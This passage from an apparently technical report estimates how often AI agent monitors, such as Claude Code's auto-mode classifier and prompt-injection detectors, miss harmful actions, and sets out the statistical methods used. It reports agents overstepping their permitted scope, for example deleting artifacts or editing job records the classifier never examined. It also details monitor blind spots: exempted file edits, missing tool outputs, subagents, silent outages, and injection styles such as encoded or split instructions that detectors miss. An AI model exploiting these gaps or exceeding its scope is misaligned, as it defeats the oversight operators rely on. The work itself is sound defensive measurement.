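For the beacon search, the analysts estimated that the listening equipment would detect a working beacon within 1,730 metres with probability 0.9, and that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving a crash. If the two beacons survive or fail independently, both work with probability 0.64, and exactly one works with probability 0.32. The chance of hearing at least one is

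$$0.64 \times (1 - 0.1^2) + 0.32 \times 0.9 \approx 0.92$$

If the beacons are so close together that both survive or both fail, the chance is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. The analysts gave this second case three times the weight of the first and got 0.77, so each position within range of a ship's track kept 23% of its weight.

The new search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck on April 3, 2011, after about a week. The wreck lay in water that the beacon search had covered thoroughly. Investigators recovered one recorder with its beacon still attached, but the beacon gave no signal even when they connected it to a fully charged battery. Probably neither beacon had ever sounded, which would explain why the beacon search missed the wreck.

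Stone and colleagues had suspected this. They had drawn a second map that assumed the beacons had failed, and the wreck turned out to be in one of its high-probability areas. They write that, in hindsight, they should have computed a joint distribution over beacon failure and the wreck's position. For example, assume the wreck has a 60% chance of being in the area searched, both beacons have a 20% chance of failing together, and the ships have a 90% chance of hearing working beacons in the area.

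| Wreck | Beacons | Before the search | After silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the area | Working | 48% | 8% |
| In the area | Dead | 12% | 21% |
| Elsewhere | Working | 32% | 56% |
| Elsewhere | Dead | 8% | 14% |

Silence reduces the chance that the wreck is in the area from 60% to 30% and raises the chance that the beacons are dead from 20% to 35%. A map of positions alone doesn't record the second change.

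That omission matters when the ships go over the area again. In the joint table, a second silent pass lowers the chance that the wreck is there only from 30% to 24%, because beacons that were dead on the first pass are still dead on the second. Someone who kept only the average detection probability of 0.72 and applied it twice would get 11%. Stone and colleagues' procedure had this weakness, since it multiplied a position's weight by 0.23 for every track that came within range. The joint table also gives correct updates after other searches. If, after only the first pass, sonar with a detection probability of 0.9 finds nothing elsewhere, the chance that the wreck is in the first area rises to 81%, and the chance that the beacons are dead rises to 62%.

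A monitor may have been switched off, or given an empty log, for an agent's whole session. That one fault could explain its silence on a hundred actions, so an operator should estimate the probability that the monitor is working as well as the probability that the actions are harmful.

### A stress test of auto mode

The working directory was this kind of blind spot in the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a benchmark, AmPermBench, from 128 requests to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The requests covered four chores: deleting old git branches, cancelling old jobs on a computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services, and deleting old stored files, or artifacts. Each request had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to touch, and an action on anything else counted as harmful.

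Anthropic lets file edits inside the project skip the classifier to avoid slowing routine coding and because developers can review the edits through version control.

In AmPermBench, the project folder also held the files that recorded the cluster's jobs and the stored artifacts. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a task, it often edited those files instead. In one example, the classifier blocked a command to cancel a job that the user's request didn't cover, but didn't examine an edit that removed the same job from the record. The agent was using the tool it had available, not trying to evade the classifier.

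The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. A language model labelled each one by comparing it with the answer key. A human rechecked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined by the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits, never examined | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

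The file edits were 36.8% of all actions (93 of 253), the figure Ji and colleagues emphasize. The coverage formula needs their share of harmful actions only, which was 35.9% (51 of 142), so coverage was 64.1%. The two shares are close here but could easily have been very different. The classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it examined, and the formula gives the overall miss rate of 81.0% that Ji and colleagues report. A perfect classifier in the same position would still have missed 35.9% of the harmful actions.

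The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it examined. Its negative likelihood ratio was 0.703/0.681, or about 1.03, on examined actions and 1.01 on all actions. Of all the actions, 56.1% were harmful, compared with 56.4% of those that passed. Silence on this workload was therefore no evidence of safety. It wasn't evidence of danger either, because with so few actions, a ratio this close to one could easily be above it by chance.

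The pooled figure for coverage hides large differences between the chores.

| Chore | Harmful actions | Never examined | Coverage | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch cleanup | 22 | 0 | 100% | 77% |
| Service restart | 4 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| Job cancellation | 32 | 2 | 94% | 53% |
| Artifact cleanup | 84 | 49 | 42% | 93% |

The agent made 42 file edits while cancelling jobs, and 40 of them were harmless. Of the 51 edits it made in the other chores, 49 were harmful, all of them in artifact cleanup. The same exemption was therefore nearly safe for job cancellation but disastrous for artifact cleanup. Because a coverage figure applies only to a particular monitor and workload, a team whose agents mostly edit source code can't rely on one from a team whose project folder controls live systems.

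Ji and colleagues caution against reading these rates as auto mode's everyday performance. They deliberately made the requests ambiguous and placed permitted and forbidden targets close together, whereas Anthropic's 17% comes from cases where an agent overstepped in ordinary work. They also tested only one model, in artificial environments, in the spring of 2026. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), published in October, reports that Claude Code 2.1.288 still exempted file operations already allowed inside the working directory from the classifier.

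### Examined without the facts

Even on the actions that the classifier did examine, its silence was worthless in that test. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the AmPermBench requests on newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code, and counted only actions that reached each product's checker. Claude Code's checker let through 13 of 24 forbidden actions and 33 of 52 permitted ones, so forbidden actions got through at 0.85 times the rate of permitted ones. With so few actions, that ratio is statistically indistinguishable from one.

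Yang and colleagues then found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned, so a checker would have needed to learn those rules from somewhere else. For example, one request asked the agent to delete old artifacts for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own artifacts, but the request didn't mention ownership. Ji and colleagues describe their answer key as a mechanical application of the limits in each prompt, but Yang and colleagues' finding makes that hard to accept for most of these actions.

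So the checkers examined the actions but were unlikely to recognize the harm. Under this report's definition of coverage, such actions count as unexamined. To test the explanation, Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, then resubmitted the same actions. The ratios below follow from their miss and false-block rates.

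| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, limits stated | Ratio, original request | Ratio, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 1.0 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Adding one sentence turned Claude Code's silence from worthless evidence into strong evidence. Using a stronger model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. The improvement from the added sentence is probably larger than users would get in practice, because the researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key. Users' own rules would have gaps, and the study didn't test incomplete or mistaken rules.

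### Listing what a monitor does not see

An operator can find many blind spots before running any tests by first listing every way the agent can change something or send something out. For each one, the operator can then check whether the monitor runs, what text it receives and what happens if it returns no verdict.

The list of tools should include the user's own exceptions. When a session enters auto mode, Anthropic suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket access to the shell, but acknowledges its list of such rules is bound to be incomplete. The classifier may also have been off for some sessions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, but a command-line flag or a settings file can select another mode, including one that bypasses permission checks.

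Unexamined file edits should be sorted by how the files take effect. If an agent writes a malicious script inside the project and then runs it, the classifier checks the command but not the edit, and Anthropic instructs it to judge what the script would do. A file that another system reads automatically never gets this check. AmPermBench's job records were files of this kind, and Ji and colleagues suggest that infrastructure configuration and data pipelines could create the same gap.

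A monitor may also not receive all the relevant text. Codex's checker receives shortened tool outputs, so it can't see a warning sign in the part that was cut. Claude Code's classifier receives no tool outputs, so if an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. Yang and colleagues measured the effect of missing text using a common checking procedure with nine models. When the checkers were given the user's limits but no tool outputs, they missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, and adding the outputs reduced this to 4%. Adding outputs without the user's limits did not reduce misses overall, so a monitor may need both.

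Actions can also escape the monitor through subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent gives part of a task. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so a task the user never wanted can look fully authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the instruction when the main agent delegates, and again on the subagent's actions when the subagent finishes. The second check can only attach a warning, since the actions have already happened. An operator using a different agent should find out whether its monitor checks subagents' actions at all.

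A monitor outage can produce silence or a burst of alarms, depending on how the system treats a missing verdict. When Yang and colleagues swapped in Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's checker, it refused all 197 requests for a second-stage verdict. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, while false blocks on 224 harmless actions from another benchmark rose from 23 to 134. The extra blocks made the failure obvious. If a monitor lets actions through when it times out or crashes, the same failure would raise no alarms, and only a record of completed checks would distinguish it from a period with little to flag.

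Any list of gaps will be incomplete, and the missing ones can't be found from the monitor's own log. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) describes a way to look for them in a gate that allows or blocks commands. The researchers set up a folder of decoy files and links, recorded its state before and after each run, and compared the two. In one experiment, they found 25 harmful payloads that had escaped the gate, only because the files had changed. However, in 3 of 117 runs, the comparison could not account for objects that a command had created while it was running, because they weren't in the first snapshot.

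## Estimating the miss rate and the coverage from tests

Auto mode's 17% miss rate for overeager actions comes from 52 cases, so the classifier missed about nine. A classifier with a true miss rate of 12% or 25% could easily have had the same result. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. If the true rate were below that range, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of nine or more misses, and if it were above, there would be less than a 2.5% chance of nine or fewer. With a prior risk of 1 in 1,000, the residual risk is about 1 in 12,000 at the low end of the interval and 1 in 3,300 at the high end.

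Many AI evaluations instead report the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, which here gives 7% to 28%. This relies on a normal approximation that is poor for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Bowyer et al. recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a simple formula that is more accurate, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

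Running the same 52 cases again would narrow the interval very little. Stage 1's miss rate of 6.6% equals 3.4 cases, which isn't a whole number, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs. Averaging reduces the randomness in the classifier's verdicts, but not the randomness in which cases employees collected.

### Putting an uncertain miss rate into the update

The odds formula needs one miss rate, and a Bayesian calculation can supply it. It describes the uncertain miss rate with a Beta distribution, whose two parameters act like counts of misses and detections. An operator who starts by treating every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely has a Beta(1, 1) distribution. After $k$ misses in $n$ tests it becomes

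$$\text{Beta}(1+k,\; 1+n-k), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Nine misses in 52 give Beta(10, 44). Its mean is 18.5%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 9% and 30%.

For a single action, only the mean matters. If $g(m)$ is the density of the distribution, the chance that a harmful action passes in silence is

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{harm}) = \int_0^1 m\,g(m)\,dm = E[m]$$

so the spread drops out. With 18.5% in place of 17%, silence lowers a prior risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,400 instead of 1 in 5,900.

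The spread in the estimated miss rate does matter when many actions share the same unknown rate, as they do when the monitor stays silent over a long run of actions. Out of 100 harmful actions, a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 18.5% would usually miss between 11 and 26. If the miss rate is estimated from only the 52 cases, the plausible range widens to about 7 to 33.

Using the top of the interval "to be safe" can understate the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes one author's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The cautious upper limit on the false-positive rate implied that her chance of having the disorder was under 2%, while the mean of the paper's distribution for that rate implied about 5%. For a silent monitor, an upper limit on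 the miss rate errs towards caution, but an upper limit on the false-alarm rate makes each alarm look less serious than it is.

Some monitors have an adjustable threshold, which an operator can set to limit the miss rate. Schirmer and colleagues study one method, which chooses a threshold at which $(k+1)/(n+1)$ is no higher than the target miss rate, where $n$ is the number of labelled harmful cases and $k$ is the number of those that the monitor lets pass. With 52 such cases and a target of 10%, the threshold may let at most four pass. The miss rate on future cases will then be at most 10% on average, if they come from the same distribution as the 52.

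### No successes in 720 attempts

When a test finds no misses at all, the interval based on standard errors shrinks to zero width, as if the monitor were certainly perfect. The exact method still works. If the true rate is $q$, the chance of seeing nothing in $n$ independent trials is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% and using the fact that $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$ gives an upper 95% limit of

$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

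This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and stated it for samples of more than 30, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

The rule is well suited to a test of auto mode from the summer of 2026. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or stolen data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

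If the attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack. If a scenario either always works or never works, the test contains only 72 independent trials, and the limit is about 4%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) covers the cases in between with a standard correction for clustered samples. The correction divides the number of attempts by $1 + (b-1)\rho$, where $b$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario.

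| Correlation between runs | Effective number of attempts | Upper limit on success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

Kaur warns that using an effective sample size this way is only an approximation. The right row is also unknown, because 720 identical outcomes contain no information about the correlation.

A test with no successful attempts is better at ruling out high success rates than low ones. By Kaur's likelihood-ratio formula, 720 independent attempts without a success favour a success rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of 38, but favour 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.4.

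The test measured the model and the monitors together, so none of these figures is auto mode's miss rate. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded against the Claude models only 0.09% of the time on average. That would be two successes if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. Even if auto mode had done nothing, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance that no attack succeeded against any of the three. If about as many attacks got past the models in the auto mode runs, the monitors had around two hijacked agents to stop, and zero misses in two cases gives an upper limit of 78% on the miss rate.

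The same evaluation is more informative about the monitor in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time under Codex's automatic review, or about 137 and 42 times in 720. So the review seems to have let through about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from separate runs.

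Later in August, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a working attack on auto mode.

### How a harmful action becomes a test case

Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from sessions in which an employee denied the action or a later check flagged it, so the set excludes actions that nobody noticed. If unnoticed actions are harder for the classifier to catch, the 17% miss rate is too low. Suppose employees and later checks notice 60% of overeager actions, and the classifier misses 17% of those and 40% of the rest. Its true miss rate would then be 26%.

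Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, because it arises when doctors verify only some test results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have biopsies, and the biopsies find cancer in 50 of them. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have biopsies, and the biopsies find cancer in 5 of them. Among the people who have biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

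The correction scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size. If the 75 people biopsied after an abnormal scan are typical of all 100 with abnormal scans, about 67 of those 100 have cancer. If the 40 biopsied after a normal scan are typical of all 400 with normal scans, 50 of those 400 have cancer. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

This correction depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected detection rate would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% after such a correction, where a single missed cancer would have reduced the figure to 70%.

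The bias is worst when the monitor's alarms are the only way to discover harm, because every known case is then a detection, however many the monitor misses. A milder version affects another comparison that Anthropic published, which used only sessions its safety pipeline had already flagged. Among these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a production-level harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. If the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have had slightly more such harm per session. The announcement doesn't give the flagging rates.

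Planted test cases avoid verification bias because the tester knows in advance which actions are harmful, and they are easy to produce in large numbers. The 57 misses in Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts give an interval of about 4% to 7% for the miss rate, far narrower than the one from the 52 real cases. But that interval covers only sampling error, not the possibility that real exfiltration looks different. Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment without some assumption linking the test to deployment, since all the failures could be in kinds of cases that the test rarely includes.

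Planted cases also become less useful as tests once developers have used them to improve the monitor. In the Apollo Research exercise described earlier, Anthropic hardened auto mode against attacks that Apollo had shared, and Apollo then tested it on a set that Anthropic never saw. The hardened version caught about half of the attacks that auto mode had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those previously caught. Those changes would lower a miss rate of 12% to about 8%. The improvement carried over to unseen attacks of the same general kind, but monitors often perform much worse on unfamiliar kinds.

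Unlike tests, incident reports record real harm, and they may reveal a route that no tester had thought of. But a count of incidents has no denominator and leaves out every harm that nobody traced back to the agent, so it can show that the monitor misses something but can't give the miss rate.

### Reading a sample of the silent actions

An operator can remove most of the verification bias by checking silent actions at random. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, set out such a design for algorithms that search health records for patients with a given condition. Reviewers check every flagged record and a simple random sample of the others. If $r$ of the $N$ silent actions are in the sample and $k$ of them are harmful, the estimates are

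$$\text{total misses} \approx \frac{Nk}{r}, \qquad \text{miss rate} \approx \frac{Nk/r}{D + Nk/r}$$

where $D$ is the number of harmful actions that the monitor caught.

An audit has an advantage over a test that feeds cases straight to the classifier because it samples from everything that passed, including file edits and other actions that the monitor never examined. It therefore estimates the overall miss rate. If the log records whether the monitor ran, the same sample also gives an estimate of coverage.

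The drawback is that someone has to read many actions. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the monitor caught 83 harmful actions and missed 17, which are among the 9,877 actions it did not flag. Here is what a random sample of 500 of those unflagged actions would show.

| Misses found in the sample | Estimated misses in total | Estimated miss rate | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
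| 0 | 0 | 0% | 41% |
| 1 | 20 | 19% | 37% |
| 2 | 40 | 32% | 16% |
| 3 or more | 59 or more | 42% or more | 5% |

The monitor will most likely look perfect. By Tang and colleagues' variance formula, estimating the miss rate to within 10 percentage points would require reading about 3,100 silent actions. Estimating it to within 5 points would require reading about 6,350, nearly two thirds of the total.

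The work required grows in proportion to how rare harm is. The next table still uses auto mode's March rates for overeager actions and assumes that the total number of silent actions is much larger than the sample.

| Prior risk | Harmful share of silent actions | Readings for a 95% chance of finding a miss | Readings to find ten misses on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 580 | 1,700 | 5,800 |
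| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,900 | 17,500 | 59,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 59,000 | 176,000 | 590,000 |

An operator who only needs to know the residual risk can review fewer actions. A random sample of silent actions estimates that risk directly, without a prior or a miss rate. If a reviewer reads 3,000 of them and finds no harm, the rule of three puts the residual risk below 0.1%. That may be enough for a decision, but it is weak evidence that the monitor lowered the risk, which might have been below 0.1% without it.

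A low miss rate and a low residual risk from the same data count as a single piece of evidence. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a study of checks on language models' answers, points out that either figure determines the other once the prior risk and the share of actions flagged are fixed.

Reviewers can save effort by reading more of the actions that are more likely to be misses, such as those that auto mode's stage 2 cleared after a flag. In the 10,000-action example, that group of about 812 actions contains 10 misses, while a random sample of 812 silences would contain only 1.4 on average. Reviewers still need to randomly sample the remaining silences, or the estimate will leave out any misses among them. Tang and colleagues found in simulations that this targeting improved precision when misses were concentrated in some risk groups and helped little when the risk scores were uninformative.

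All these calculations assume that the reviewer recognizes harm. A reviewer who wrongly labels 1% of harmless actions as harmful would report about five false misses in a sample of 500, which on average contains fewer than one real miss. Checking each apparent miss again more carefully removes most of these errors, but it doesn't find harmful actions that the reviewer judged harmless. In the study described earlier, human auditors of AI research approved nearly half of the sabotaged work.

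Having experts read the alarms while a cheap model skims the cases the monitor didn't flag would bias the estimates. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the medical equivalent, differential verification bias, in which doctors confirm positive results with a better reference test than they use for negative ones. This makes the test under study look better on both detection and false alarms. A similar problem limits what a search by a second model alone can show. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the affected chats, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. After setting aside those from its own teams and from deliberate red-teaming, Anthropic had staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and they found no clearly concerning misuse.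 This is good evidence about the flagged transcripts, but finding out what Sonnet 5 missed would take a random sample of the chats it didn't flag.

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) analyses a similar audit for search systems and derives a lower limit on the detection rate. The limit holds only if the operator finalizes the system and the sampling rule before looking at the labels. A team that adjusts its monitor after each miss has to draw a new sample to measure the adjusted version.

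### Kinds of harm that have not turned up yet

Even a large random sample will lack some kinds of harm. There is a way to estimate how much is missing, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose reviewers have a random sample of 60 harmful actions and sort them into 13 kinds. Four kinds account for 48 of the actions, three kinds have two actions each, and six kinds have just one. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next harmful action is of a new kind is

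$$\frac{\text{kinds seen exactly once}}{\text{number of actions}} = \frac{6}{60} = 10\%$$

This works because one of the 60 actions, picked at random, can stand in for the next action. It is unlike all the others only if it is the only one of its kind, which has a probability of 6/60. Statisticians call the share of future actions that are of unseen kinds the missing mass. With only 60 actions, it could plausibly be anything from near zero to about 20%.

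The missing mass can serve as an estimate of the gap in coverage. If the monitor examines all 13 known kinds and catches nothing new, its coverage is about 90%. In the earlier example, that level of coverage raised the overall miss rate from 17% to 25%.

Software testers use the same idea for fuzzing, in which a tool feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program and checks for crashes. After a long campaign with no crash, the next input could still cause one. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, use the chance that the next input reaches new code as an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. When a tool generates inputs blindly, testers can estimate the chance of reaching new code by Good–Turing, counting each part of the code as a kind.

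Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by capture–recapture, and an operator can do the same with harmful actions. The method needs two independent finders. Suppose the monitor flags 50 harmful actions in a month, employees separately report 20, and 10 are on both lists. The monitor caught 10 of the employees' 20, so its estimated detection rate is 50%. Its 50 detections are then about half of the total:

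$$\text{total} \approx \frac{50 \times 20}{10} = 100$$

The two lists contain 60 different actions, so about 40 escaped both.

Defect seeding uses planted cases instead of a second finder to estimate how many real cases were missed. A software manager hides 20 known bugs in a program, and the testers find 15 of them along with 12 real ones. If real bugs are as hard to find as planted ones, the program had about 16 real bugs and about four are left. Evaluators can test a monitor the same way by planting harmful actions in live sessions. This tests the whole chain, including whether the monitor was on and whether the action reached it.

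### Attackers, shared blind spots and labels

Good–Turing assumes that future harmful actions come from the same distribution as past ones. That is reasonable for an agent's honest mistakes if neither the agent nor its work changes much. But attackers choose methods because they work, so once someone publishes a kind of attack, it can account for most cases within a month even if there were none the year before.

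Fuzzing researchers have measured a similar problem. Modern "greybox" fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and build on them, so the chance of hitting a given bug rises during the campaign. Böhme and colleagues found that estimators for blind fuzzing then substantially understate the remaining risk, and they developed corrections. Human attackers also build on partial successes, which affects how to count red-team tests. Kaur argues that a hundred probes by an expert who adapts each one to the previous reply count as one trial.

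Capture–recapture fails when the monitor and the employees tend to notice the same actions. Suppose 50 of the month's 100 harmful actions are obvious and 50 are subtle. The monitor catches 45 obvious ones and 5 subtle ones, and employees report 20, all obvious, so both lists are as long as in the first example. The monitor will have caught about 18 of the 20 that employees reported. The estimated total is then 50 × 20/18, or about 56, and the monitor's estimated detection rate is 90%, although the true rate is 50%.

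SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months and flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. Taken literally, this overlap implies a detection rate of 100%. It is good evidence about behaviour that employees notice, but there may be plenty that they don't. Planted cases can also make the detection rate look too high if the people who write them think of the same tricks as the monitor's developers.

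The Good–Turing estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of attack, which nobody has fixed. If reviewers label each of the 60 actions as its own kind, the missing mass is 100%. If they use only two broad labels, such as "overreach" and "injection", it is zero. Willison first presented the August attack on auto mode as prompt injection. Three days later he accepted a commenter's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction, and described it as a confused environment attack. If the 60 actions already included ordinary injections, adding this attack would give a missing mass of 6/61 (9.8%) under the same label, or 7/61 (11.5%) under its own. Reviewers can at least choose the categories before they look at the data, and report how much the estimate changes with finer or coarser ones.

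### Assuming the worst that the evidence allows

An operator who trusts none of these estimates can use conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed for safety-critical software in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The operator specifies only a belief they can defend, rather than a full prior distribution, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief.

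Conservative inference avoids the need to choose a full starting distribution, a choice that has a large effect when a test finds no misses. After 100 clean tests, the mean miss rate is 1.0% if the starting distribution is Beta(1, 1) and 0.5% if it is Beta(0.5, 0.5). Both are commonly called "neutral", but Winkler and colleagues object that they aren't neutral in these problems, since they put half their weight on miss rates above 50%. They recommend a carefully considered starting distribution instead. Conservative inference is for operators who can't justify one in that much detail.

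Suppose an operator is 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 5% and assumes nothing else about it. Before any tests, the worst case is a 90% chance of a 5% miss rate and a 10% chance that the monitor misses everything, which averages to 14.5%. After 20 tests with no misses, the worst-case average falls to 5.2%, because a monitor that missed nearly everything would have failed some of them. After 100 such tests, it is 5.04%.

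The worst-case estimate of the miss rate never falls below 5%, however many tests the monitor passes. The stated belief allows a true miss rate of exactly 5%, so the worst case puts the 90% probability at that value. The drawback is that the estimate after 100 clean tests is five times the 1.0% from Beta(1, 1), and only a stronger starting belief could lower it.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the harmful actions the monitor will face. If the operator's 10% doubt is that real attackers will use a method absent from the tests, and that the monitor will always miss it, the 100 clean results do not reduce that doubt. The worst-case miss rate then stays at 14.5%.

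## Prompt-injection monitors facing unfamiliar attacks

Developers can estimate how a monitor will handle attack methods missing from its tests by holding back some known kinds of attack and testing the monitor on those. These attacks are out-of-distribution, meaning that the developers used no attacks of that kind to train the monitor or set its threshold. Prompt-injection monitors have missed anywhere from almost none to all of such attacks, and a monitor's results on familiar attacks do little to predict how many it will miss.

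### Why a random split overstates detection

Developers usually test a classifier by pooling labelled examples, training on a random part of the pool and testing on the rest. Examples from one source tend to share an author, a template or a layout. A random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set, so a classifier can score well by recognizing an example's source. Cross-validation repeats the split until every example has been tested, but each source still appears in both sets.

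In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the effect with linear probes on language model activations. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including jailbreaks, injections in emails and tool outputs, and ordinary text. Most of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless text, so identifying a prompt's dataset was usually enough to label it. A separate classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time.

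To remove this advantage, Fomin trained on all the datasets except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 in this leave-one-dataset-out test. On three other models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The miss rate can change far more than the AUROC. One of the datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to make a model reveal a password. The probe caught 99.5% of them when the training data included other Mosscap prompts, and 79.4% when Fomin left Mosscap out. The two figures come from different samples, but they suggest a miss rate of 0.5% on familiar attacks and 20.6% on unfamiliar ones. An operator who used the 0.5% rate for unfamiliar attacks would underestimate the residual risk by a factor of about 40.

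Results for the other held-out datasets varied widely. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which arrive through tool outputs, and 71.4% of those in LLMail-Inject, which arrive in emails. The same kind of probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of the InjecAgent attacks. A good result on one held-out dataset is therefore weak evidence about another dataset or another model.

Fomin also looked for shortcuts that might explain the gap, using a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features. A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight in the classifier fell by at least half when one of the datasets was left out of training. Shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. But deleting the Llama shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts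 cause the gap. Seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data did not close the gap.

### Withholding a whole kind of attack

Separate datasets can still contain the same attack methods, so a stricter test leaves a whole kind of attack out of training. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) ran such a test with 5,441 synthetic prompts and a small language model that several released detectors also use. On a random split, the classifier got every test prompt right, but about 70% of those prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then removed three kinds of attack from training: encoded or disguised instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set that included them.

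That figure depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of a familiar kind but only about 45% of those of withheld kinds. Among the withheld kinds, it caught 88% of the split instructions but only 18% of the encoded ones. Since 60% of the test attacks were of withheld kinds, the classifier missed 33% of all attacks. If only 10% had been of withheld kinds, it would have missed about 5.5%.

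Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on a test of those kinds of attack from 66.7% to 96.5%, but the classifier then tended to flag anything encoded. On new prompts with other encodings, it caught 96% of the malicious ones, up from 23%, and flagged 91% of the harmless ones, up from 8%. Its negative likelihood ratio for encoded text fell from 0.83 to 0.43, so silence became better evidence of safety, though the classifier was now rarely silent on encoded text.

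An attack may be unfamiliar to one detector but not to another. ProtectAI v2, which Akhi tested without retraining, caught all 300 encoded attacks in the main test, probably because its own training data covered more kinds of attack. But it caught only 37% of 60 human-written injections from a public dataset.

A change of subject can also make an attack unfamiliar. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested classifiers on attacks phrased in the vocabulary of four fields. A DistilBERT classifier caught at least 99% of the attacks in medicine, law and finance but only 43.5% of those in computer code. A simpler classifier based on word frequencies caught 91.6% of the same code attacks.

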